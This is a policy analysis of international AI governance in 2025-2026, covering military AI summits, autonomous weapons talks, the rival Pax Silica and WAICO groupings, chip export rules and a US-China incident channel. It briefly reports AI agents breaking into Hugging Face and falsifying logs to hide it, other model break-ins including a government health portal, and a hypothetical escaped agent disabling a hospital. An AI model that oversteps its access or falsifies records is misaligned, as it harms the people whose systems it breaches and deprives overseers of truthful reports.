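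The declaration was not binding, but the countries behind it held a full meeting and set up working groups. The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. This is the clearest case of American withdrawal ending an international AI effort. The United States had organised the process, and nobody else took it over.

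A separate series of summits on military AI continued because other countries ran it. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two, and Spain hosted the third. The numbers in the table come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | United States endorsed | China endorsed | Countries endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | More than 50 |
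| Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | 40 |

China's refusal in Seoul did not reduce the number of signatories. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When both China and the United States refused in A Coruña, the number fell by about a third. Three summits are too few to prove that the American refusal caused the fall, but delegates gave a plausible explanation. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some countries hesitated to sign because of tension between the United States and Europe and uncertainty about how that relationship would develop. An American refusal can apparently deter countries that agree with a text but worry about offending Washington.

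The outcome document was also weaker in content. RSIS found that it omitted three of the five core recommendations in a report that an international commission had worked on for 18 months. RSIS was unsure whether there would be another summit.

The same American policy had less effect at the UN. In October 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of a "global governance regime" that would put American soldiers under central control. Other governments adopted the resolution and agreed to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026.

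### Rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person stepping in. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

The United States has used that power under both parties. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists the United States, India, Israel and Russia as the countries that repeatedly blocked talks on a binding treaty, which more than 120 countries support. In December 2024, while Biden was president, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for new consultations on the subject. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few governments, notably the United States, vigorously opposed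 them.

The talks made some progress on substance. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports growing support for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. Most countries also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States, however, argued that such control was useful guidance on obeying the law, not an existing legal requirement. On that view, an army could do without human control whenever it had another way to comply.

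The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as much weaker than earlier drafts, though a record number of countries now supported negotiating binding rules.

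The members met again in November to decide what to do next. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year, and nearly 100 countries pushed for quick action, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. On November 21, negotiators agreed to work for two years towards a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding.

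The United States therefore got its way on the important point of avoiding a commitment to binding rules, but not on the timetable. It is hard to say how much would have changed if Washington had supported a treaty, since Russia or Israel could still have blocked one. But American support would have left them somewhat more isolated, and might have made allies more willing to take the subject to another forum.

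Governments could still move the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or negotiate separately, as they did over landmines. The resulting treaty would probably be stronger, but fewer military powers would join it. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed immediate negotiations, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

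American opposition has done the most damage in forums that the United States ran or that required consensus. When a majority could decide, as with the scientific panel, opposition mostly showed how isolated Washington was. But a majority can only set up work that doesn't need the cooperation of the countries it outvoted, so it can't impose limits on frontier models.

### Did China fill the gap?

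China has used the opportunity. It signed the Paris statement when the United States refused, and it voted for the UN panel. Immediately after Kratsios spoke to the Security Council in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said his government supported a central role for the UN in AI governance, NBC News reports. China has also founded its own body, WAICO, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

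But China did not replace the United States in most of these forums. Like the United States, it refused to sign the military AI document in A Coruña. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst, Jin, who explains that Beijing found terms such as "responsible use" vague and thought the framework could entrench Western dominance of the technology. Bruun and colleagues report that in the autonomous weapons talks, China sided with the United States, Russia and Israel in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" systems. Most countries wanted to drop the word, partly because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property.

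Smaller countries did most of the organising. Spain and Costa Rica guided the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first session, and a Dutch diplomat chaired the expert talks on autonomous weapons. These governments can keep talks going and write a sensible text, but they cannot replace the United States or China in an agreement to limit frontier AI.

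China is likely to influence which issues the UN's work prioritizes. After the vote in February 2026, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI, as a "core issue". Many developing countries want the same thing, so China is hardly imposing it. But if American officials stay at the working level and talk mainly about adoption, neither power will press much for discussion of limits on the most dangerous models. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly, where the United States has no veto, would decide on any extension.

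## Must countries choose between the American and the Chinese groupings?

Alongside the UN talks, the United States and China have each set up a grouping. The American one, Pax Silica, deals mainly with the supply chains behind AI. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) deals mainly with technical standards, training and access for developing countries. Nothing in Pax Silica's two declarations stops a member from joining WAICO, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. In August 2026, however, the US State Department drafted a letter telling its partners to choose between the two.

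### Pax Silica

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine of them joined around a summit in Washington in June. The newer members include India, Germany, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts vary, partly because both the European Union and several of its member countries have signed. Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips, attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

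Signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, from minerals and chips to frontier models. They intend to watch foreign investment more closely, respond together to unfairly cheap exports, and build trusted data centres and cables. They also agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding.

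Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, presents it as part of a race. In remarks on the website of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, he names three things the United States has to win: innovation, market share and secure supply chains. Winning market share means making American-led systems "the global default". Pax Silica is clearly a coalition for staying ahead rather than a coalition for safety, under the distinction drawn at the start.

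Members mostly gain business opportunities. They can take part in joint investment projects, and the June summit brought their officials together with AI companies and investors. The terms can be contentious. The Philippines, which joined in April, plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone for AI and advanced manufacturing. Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said in May that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty.

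The AI Opportunity Statement is separate from the declaration and a looser commitment. Thirty-five countries signed it on June 25, 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* describes the statement's subject as regulatory policy. In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) treats signing it as a symbolic act by which a government declares a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States.

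### WAICO

WAICO has a more formal structure. Its founding agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists the 29 countries that signed on July 16, 2026. Most are developing countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, and Russia is also a founder. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

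On November 9, the Chinese foreign ministry put the number of signatures at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). But a treaty normally binds a government only after that government ratifies or accepts it. China became the first to ratify when its legislature voted on November 6, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on November 26, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). WAICO is therefore larger than Pax Silica by number of signatures and has a stronger legal form, but it was still being set up in November.

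RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The RCC is an organisation for communications authorities, mostly in former Soviet countries. The Russian account adds joint research and education, help with using AI in industry and medicine, and coordination of national strategies. China has also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, but The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) notes that the figure comes from state media and has not been independently confirmed.

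The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's founding conference and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some of the legitimacy that developing countries look for in the UN, though WAICO is not a UN body and has its headquarters in one of the two countries that dominate the technology.

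| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Members include | United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, India, Kazakhstan | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kazakhstan |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty creating an international organisation |
| Main subjects | Chips, minerals, energy, data centres, investment | Technical standards, open-source AI, training |
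| What members are offered | Investment projects and, for trusted partners, advanced technology | Training, shared research and technology, a say in standards |

### Why Kazakhstan could join both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. American officials had celebrated it as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia. Pax Silica needs suppliers like Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, because China has used its near-monopoly on some such minerals to retaliate in trade disputes. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, nevertheless went to Shanghai and praised WAICO as a potential leading institution for global AI.

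The two memberships don't formally conflict because they cover different things. Kazakhstan can sell minerals to a South Korean chipmaker and send civil servants on a Chinese training course without breaking its commitments to either grouping. Even where Pax Silica members agree to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, they agree to enforce their "respective policies", so each government can write its own.

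Conflicts are more likely when Kazakhstan has to buy something. If it built a government data centre with Huawei equipment, Washington might not regard the centre as part of a "trusted" network. If WAICO's technical standards turned out to suit Chinese systems best, a country that adopted them might find American systems harder to use. A government could probably manage a few such conflicts one at a time, but they would become harder to avoid as each grouping turned its general principles into projects.

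### The letter to 35 governments

On August 14, 2026, Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc reports that Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groupings, had alarmed Washington by doing so. In the letter, the State Department warns the signatories that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", calls the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and warns against "duplicative initiatives". The draft mentions neither China nor WAICO, but "duplicative initiatives" probably refers to WAICO.

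The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Next Web reported later in August that the department still had not sent the letter. The draft may have been a serious plan, or one office's version that others would have softened.

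The letter's argument has an obvious weakness. Only 25 governments had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so the letter would have held at least ten of the 35 to the spirit of a document they had not signed. The rest had signed an explicitly non-binding text that did not mention exclusivity. Washington could still punish a country that ignored the letter, for example by leaving it out of investment projects, but it would be enforcing a condition it had added after the country joined.

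Demanding exclusivity would also make the American club less attractive. A country that can belong to both groupings keeps WAICO's benefits when it joins Pax Silica. Under the letter it would have to give them up, and a rival club keeps countries out when joining would mean losing the rival's benefits. This would matter little to countries that already rely on American technology or protection, such as Japan. Indonesia and Brazil, which are WAICO founders and have not joined Pax Silica, might decide against joining.

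A better argument for the letter is that if members share plans for protecting chip technology, Washington has reason to worry about a member that also shares technology with China. But the United States could deal with that by limiting who sees the plans or asking for specific safeguards, without forbidding membership of an organisation that runs training courses.

### The San Francisco Declaration

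The United States tried a different way of getting more commitment from its partners on November 15, 2026. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten signatories already belonged to Pax Silica. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration's text and the State Department's announcement.

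Most of the declaration defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or too much economic power. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on. The declaration uses the American term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some participants.

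The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department listed five proposals:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important sectors of the economy;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The San Francisco Declaration does not commit its signatories to staying out of WAICO, but none of the ten is among the WAICO signatories named by 360.ru and EIN Presswire. Kazakhstan has not signed the declaration. Washington may be building a smaller circle of committed partners within Pax Silica, which would be a gentler way of getting what was demanded in the letter. So far 35 countries have signed the Opportunity Statement, 25 the Pax Silica Declaration and ten the San Francisco Declaration. This looks like the usual trade-off between how many countries join an agreement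 and how much it commits them to, but more may sign the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to do so the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said on November 16 that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. American officials had said at Pax Silica's launch that they did not mean to isolate any country.

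The State Department announced the declaration four days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Mao did not threaten to cancel the meeting and said the two governments were still in contact about it, so Beijing apparently did not see the declaration as a reason to stop talking.

### What the groupings do for safety

Neither Pax Silica declaration requires members to test AI models, report accidents or hold back dangerous development. The original declaration describes "trustworthy systems" as essential to security and prosperity but does not define them. "Security" in the San Francisco text mostly means keeping technology and infrastructure away from hostile actors. A company in a member country could release a model that helps people make biological weapons without violating any specific commitment in either text.

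Protecting technology from theft can still make AI safer. If a criminal group or a foreign army stole a frontier model's weights, it could remove the safeguards and use the model however it liked. The definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include model weights, since it covers software whose theft would give a hostile actor a military advantage. The working group on security and resilience could write common rules for guarding weights. But the signatories have not promised to do so, and another working group might work against such rules if its members take "pro-innovation" to mean fewer rules for developers.

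Amodei and O'Keefe propose that a coalition share its technology only with members that regulate dangerous AI at home. Pax Silica has no such condition, so it offers little evidence about whether a coalition can spread safety rules.

WAICO does not obviously do better. Its official aims include safe and fair AI, but public accounts of its work describe no duty to test models or report accidents. Supporting open-source AI could even make it harder to limit the release of the weights of dangerous models. In a position paper published the same month, China insisted on each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology, according to The Next Web. If WAICO follows that principle, it will probably leave safety rules to national governments, which is also what Kratsios wants.

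Each grouping includes one of the two leading AI countries and leaves out the other, which limits what either could do even if its members wanted strict rules.

The two groupings could still borrow from the bodies that already do safety work. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) belong to the network of government institutes that tests AI models together. Pax Silica could adopt the network's methods instead of inventing its own. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, so it could propose the same methods in Shanghai. Sharing methods this way would be much harder if Washington made countries choose between the groupings.

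### How reliable is American technology?

Countries will join a grouping for its benefits only if they expect to keep receiving them. When 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement on June 25, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two most advanced models was still in force.

The interruption was short, but it would worry anyone planning to run a hospital or a tax office on an American model. O'Keefe wanted the coalition's benefits to be easy to withdraw so that members would follow its rules. This works only if members who follow the rules can keep the benefits. The June order was about an American company's models, so a partner government could have followed every Pax Silica principle and still lost access.

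Membership has not guaranteed easy access to chips either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet the November chip rule requires a licence for exports to Singapore, as it does for exports to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which are founders of WAICO.

The power to withdraw a model quickly is valuable for safety. If a model turned out to be far more dangerous than its makers thought, few people would want the government to consult 25 partners first. But Washington could publish the conditions under which it would withdraw a model, and promise partners an older model while the newer one is unavailable. It could also let partners' safety testers and cyberdefenders keep using the withdrawn model under supervision.

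The G7 would be a natural group for supervised access, since its members are close allies with skilled testers. But Canada and France have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and three countries that have signed it, India, Israel and Singapore, are not in the G7. If the G7 countries received better access than Pax Silica members, India would have reason to question the value of its Pax Silica membership.

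Chinese open-weight models have an advantage here, because nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open Gemma models and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026.

These figures do not show that the June order drove users to Chinese models. They don't compare downloads before and after the order, and one user or automated system can download the same model many times. They also leave out closed American models such as Claude, which people use over the internet rather than download. Chinese models were already cheap and nearly as capable as American ones, which is probably enough to explain most of their popularity. A better test would be to track which models the foreign customers who lost access in June were using a few months later.

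China is not a fully reliable supplier either. Some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed, and a country that depends on Qwen would have to look elsewhere if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions. Beijing has also used minerals in trade disputes, which suggests it would be willing to use AI the same way. A cautious government therefore has good reason to want access to both countries' technology, and a letter from Washington would not change that.

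## Are US-China talks on AI safety compatible with a coalition that excludes China?

In August 2026, while the State Department was drafting its letter to tell partners to choose between groupings, the Treasury Department was preparing to talk to China about AI safety. The US and China have since agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In November their presidents met in the same week that the US tightened its chip controls and signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. So the talks and the coalition can coexist, but it is less clear whether the coalition makes the talks more or less productive.

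### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results modest. They consider the main achievement to be a November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to this, since neither had said it wanted to give AI such control.

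Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". The White House fact sheet on the summit covered aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran. The Telegraph India's article on the fact sheet, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, doesn't mention anything about AI.

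### The Washington agreement

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models the same month.

On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Five days after the proposal, at the end of a Trump-Xi summit in Washington, the White House announced that Beijing had accepted.

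ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the US and Chinese governments' nearly identical statements side by side. Both announce a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

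Trump did not want to go much further. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On September 26, the day after the summit ended, he ruled out integrating with China on AI, according to CBS News. This was compatible with the agreement, since two governments can warn each other about accidents without developing AI together. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, opened a hotline in 1963 and continued to compete in nuclear weapons.

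### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. Most of what they reportedly agreed on AI is known only from American officials' later statements.

| Commitment | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September) | Written statements from both governments | A published agenda |
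| Incident channel (September) | Written statements from both governments | Staff, a threshold for alerts, a start date |
| More communication on AI risks, with AI under human control (November) | Chinese written account | Any specific measure |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Remarks by Trump | Content and timetable |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November) | Remarks by Bessent | A text, a definition of "major", any monitoring |

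Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. It attributes the idea only to Xi and mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that China's readout also said both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account by then.

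Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The same day, Bessent gave two different descriptions of an understanding on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow drones to choose targets once a commander had approved the attack.

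VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. An officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao worries that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

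If China confirmed it, the understanding would go well beyond the one on nuclear weapons. But in February both countries refused to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI, which is reason to doubt that either has accepted a strict rule.

### Is the incident channel working?

The channel was not working in mid-November, according to sources cited by Reuters. VOA's summary of that report says the governments were still relying mainly on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

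Part of the delay may be practical. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Ohio. The company has to notice and tell the Chinese government, which has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. An official in Washington then has to understand the warning and believe it. If any of these steps fails, the hospital's staff may spend days trying to work out which criminal or foreign military caused the shutdown.

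It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public accounts of Shenzhen do not mention such an exchange. But other talks have continued. Officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

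### The chip rule of the same week

The Commerce Department announced its rule on Chinese use of foreign data centres on November 15, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration the same day. Many reports date the rule to November 16, when the bureau filed it for public inspection. The rule took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

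The licence requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the rule also covers clusters much too small to train a frontier model. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

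Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to Chinese companies. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

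The rule could still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until January 19. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a new law.

Unusually, the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent also set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent was therefore responsible for persuading China to share warnings about AI while cutting its access to computing power.

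China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, an honour Chinese leaders had rarely given a visitor in nearly five decades.

### Did pressure bring China to the table?

Bessent said in May that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The welcome in Shenzhen offers some support for this view. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best option for doing so.

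But a government can want fewer chip controls without being willing to accept AI safety measures. Xi could be friendly to Trump without telling him about accidents at a Chinese laboratory.

The timing does not fit Bessent's explanation very well either. Pax Silica already existed when the talks resumed in May 2026, but pressure on chips was easing, and Washington had approved large chip sales to Chinese companies over the previous several months. The two governments agreed on the incident channel in September, so the November chip rule and the San Francisco Declaration cannot have caused it.

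Fear of an accident may explain more. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that nationwide chaos from a rogue AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank believes the party probably worries most about an American company rushing to release a model it cannot control. If so, the Hugging Face break-in would have given Beijing a reason to want a warning system regardless of what Washington did about chips.

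### Does exclusion limit what China will share?

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as a list of China's conditions. In it, CCTV asked the United States to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies too.

The Center for American Progress believes Washington has largely met the condition about its own companies. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and the government's testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. But the framework is secret, so Beijing would have to take much of this on trust.

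Security is harder to separate from competition, and the coalition adds to the difficulty. The US government gave both security and commercial reasons for the chip rule, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a request for information about Chinese models was meant to improve security or to gain a commercial advantage.

The rule may also give Chinese companies a reason to hide accidents. If an agent escaped from a cluster of rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, reporting the escape could show Washington where the chips were, and the company could lose access to them. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. Aviation regulators often make a similar promise to pilots who report their own mistakes.

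Still, China has reasons for secrecy other than its exclusion. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart for reasons unrelated to chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up in AI, which complicates any cooperation. This belief would be a complication even without Pax Silica. And Beijing accepted the incident channel within five days of the American proposal, while the older chip controls were still in force.

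Both explanations could be partly right, because pressure might persuade China to attend talks while exclusion limits what it says there. If pressure produces cooperation, China should promise more on AI safety after the United States tightens its controls and less after it loosens them. If exclusion is the main obstacle, China's warnings should become less detailed after the controls tighten. China should also share more with governments that do not exclude it than with the United States. Singapore's government would be an example if it stayed out of measures that exclude China.

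The November rule provides a first, weak test. China put less in writing about AI after the rule than it had in September, which suggests that exclusion harms the talks. But Washington published even less, and both sides may have been saving their announcements for another summit a few weeks away. The military understanding would be evidence that pressure works if China confirmed it. Comparing how quickly and fully China reported accidents through the incident channel before and after changes in American chip policy would provide much better evidence, but the channel has not opened yet.

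### What the talks mean for other countries

Other countries also need warnings. VOA reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would have learned nothing from a US-China channel, even though it is an American ally and a founder of Pax Silica.

A two-country agreement could still lead to a wider one. In 2024 the United States and China held their Geneva talks and supported each other's UN resolutions within a few months. American and Soviet officials also drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before other governments signed it. They needed those governments to sign because the treaty's main purpose was to stop other countries from building bombs. But an incident channel can work with only two members, so Washington and Beijing have less reason to include others.

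Trump seems to prefer a bilateral deal to a wider regime. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, and a day later he announced guardrails with Xi. China says it wants the UN to have a central role, and it has its own organisation, WAICO. It can therefore negotiate with Washington without giving up its claim to speak for a wider membership.

Developing countries have reason to be suspicious of an arrangement between the US and China. Pakistan warned that slowing AI could shut others out. That concern would apply to guardrails that Trump and Xi wrote together and expected other countries to follow, but not to the incident channel, which restricts nobody.

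American allies have a different concern, which is that Washington could settle safety rules with their main competitor without consulting them. The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States coordinate with allies before seriously considering joint testing with China. Camp and Bachman treat cooperation with Britain and Japan more as a fallback if competition prevents progress with Beijing.

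The chip rule may also help a wider agreement, because it gives data centres around the world a strong reason to find out who owns the companies renting their chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors checking a limit on AI development would need much the same information. For now, though, the information helps Washington keep computing power from Chinese companies, and Beijing is unlikely to trust a verification system that began for that purpose unless it can see the records too.

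## Which proposals combine a coalition with a wider agreement?

Checks on data centres could serve both a coalition and a wider agreement if China could see the records and benefit from passing. Some proposals would let any country, including China, buy advanced chips if it followed certain safety rules. Others would withhold the chips from China regardless of what it did, and offer American restraint instead.

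### Chips for countries with certified rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining four institutions that governments might take decades to build. Each country would start with its own rules for the largest training runs. Companies would tell their government about a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting.

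An International AI Agency would then make the national rules compatible and check that governments applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, much as in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would also pool their largest training runs in a joint project with AI companies, at heavily guarded sites.

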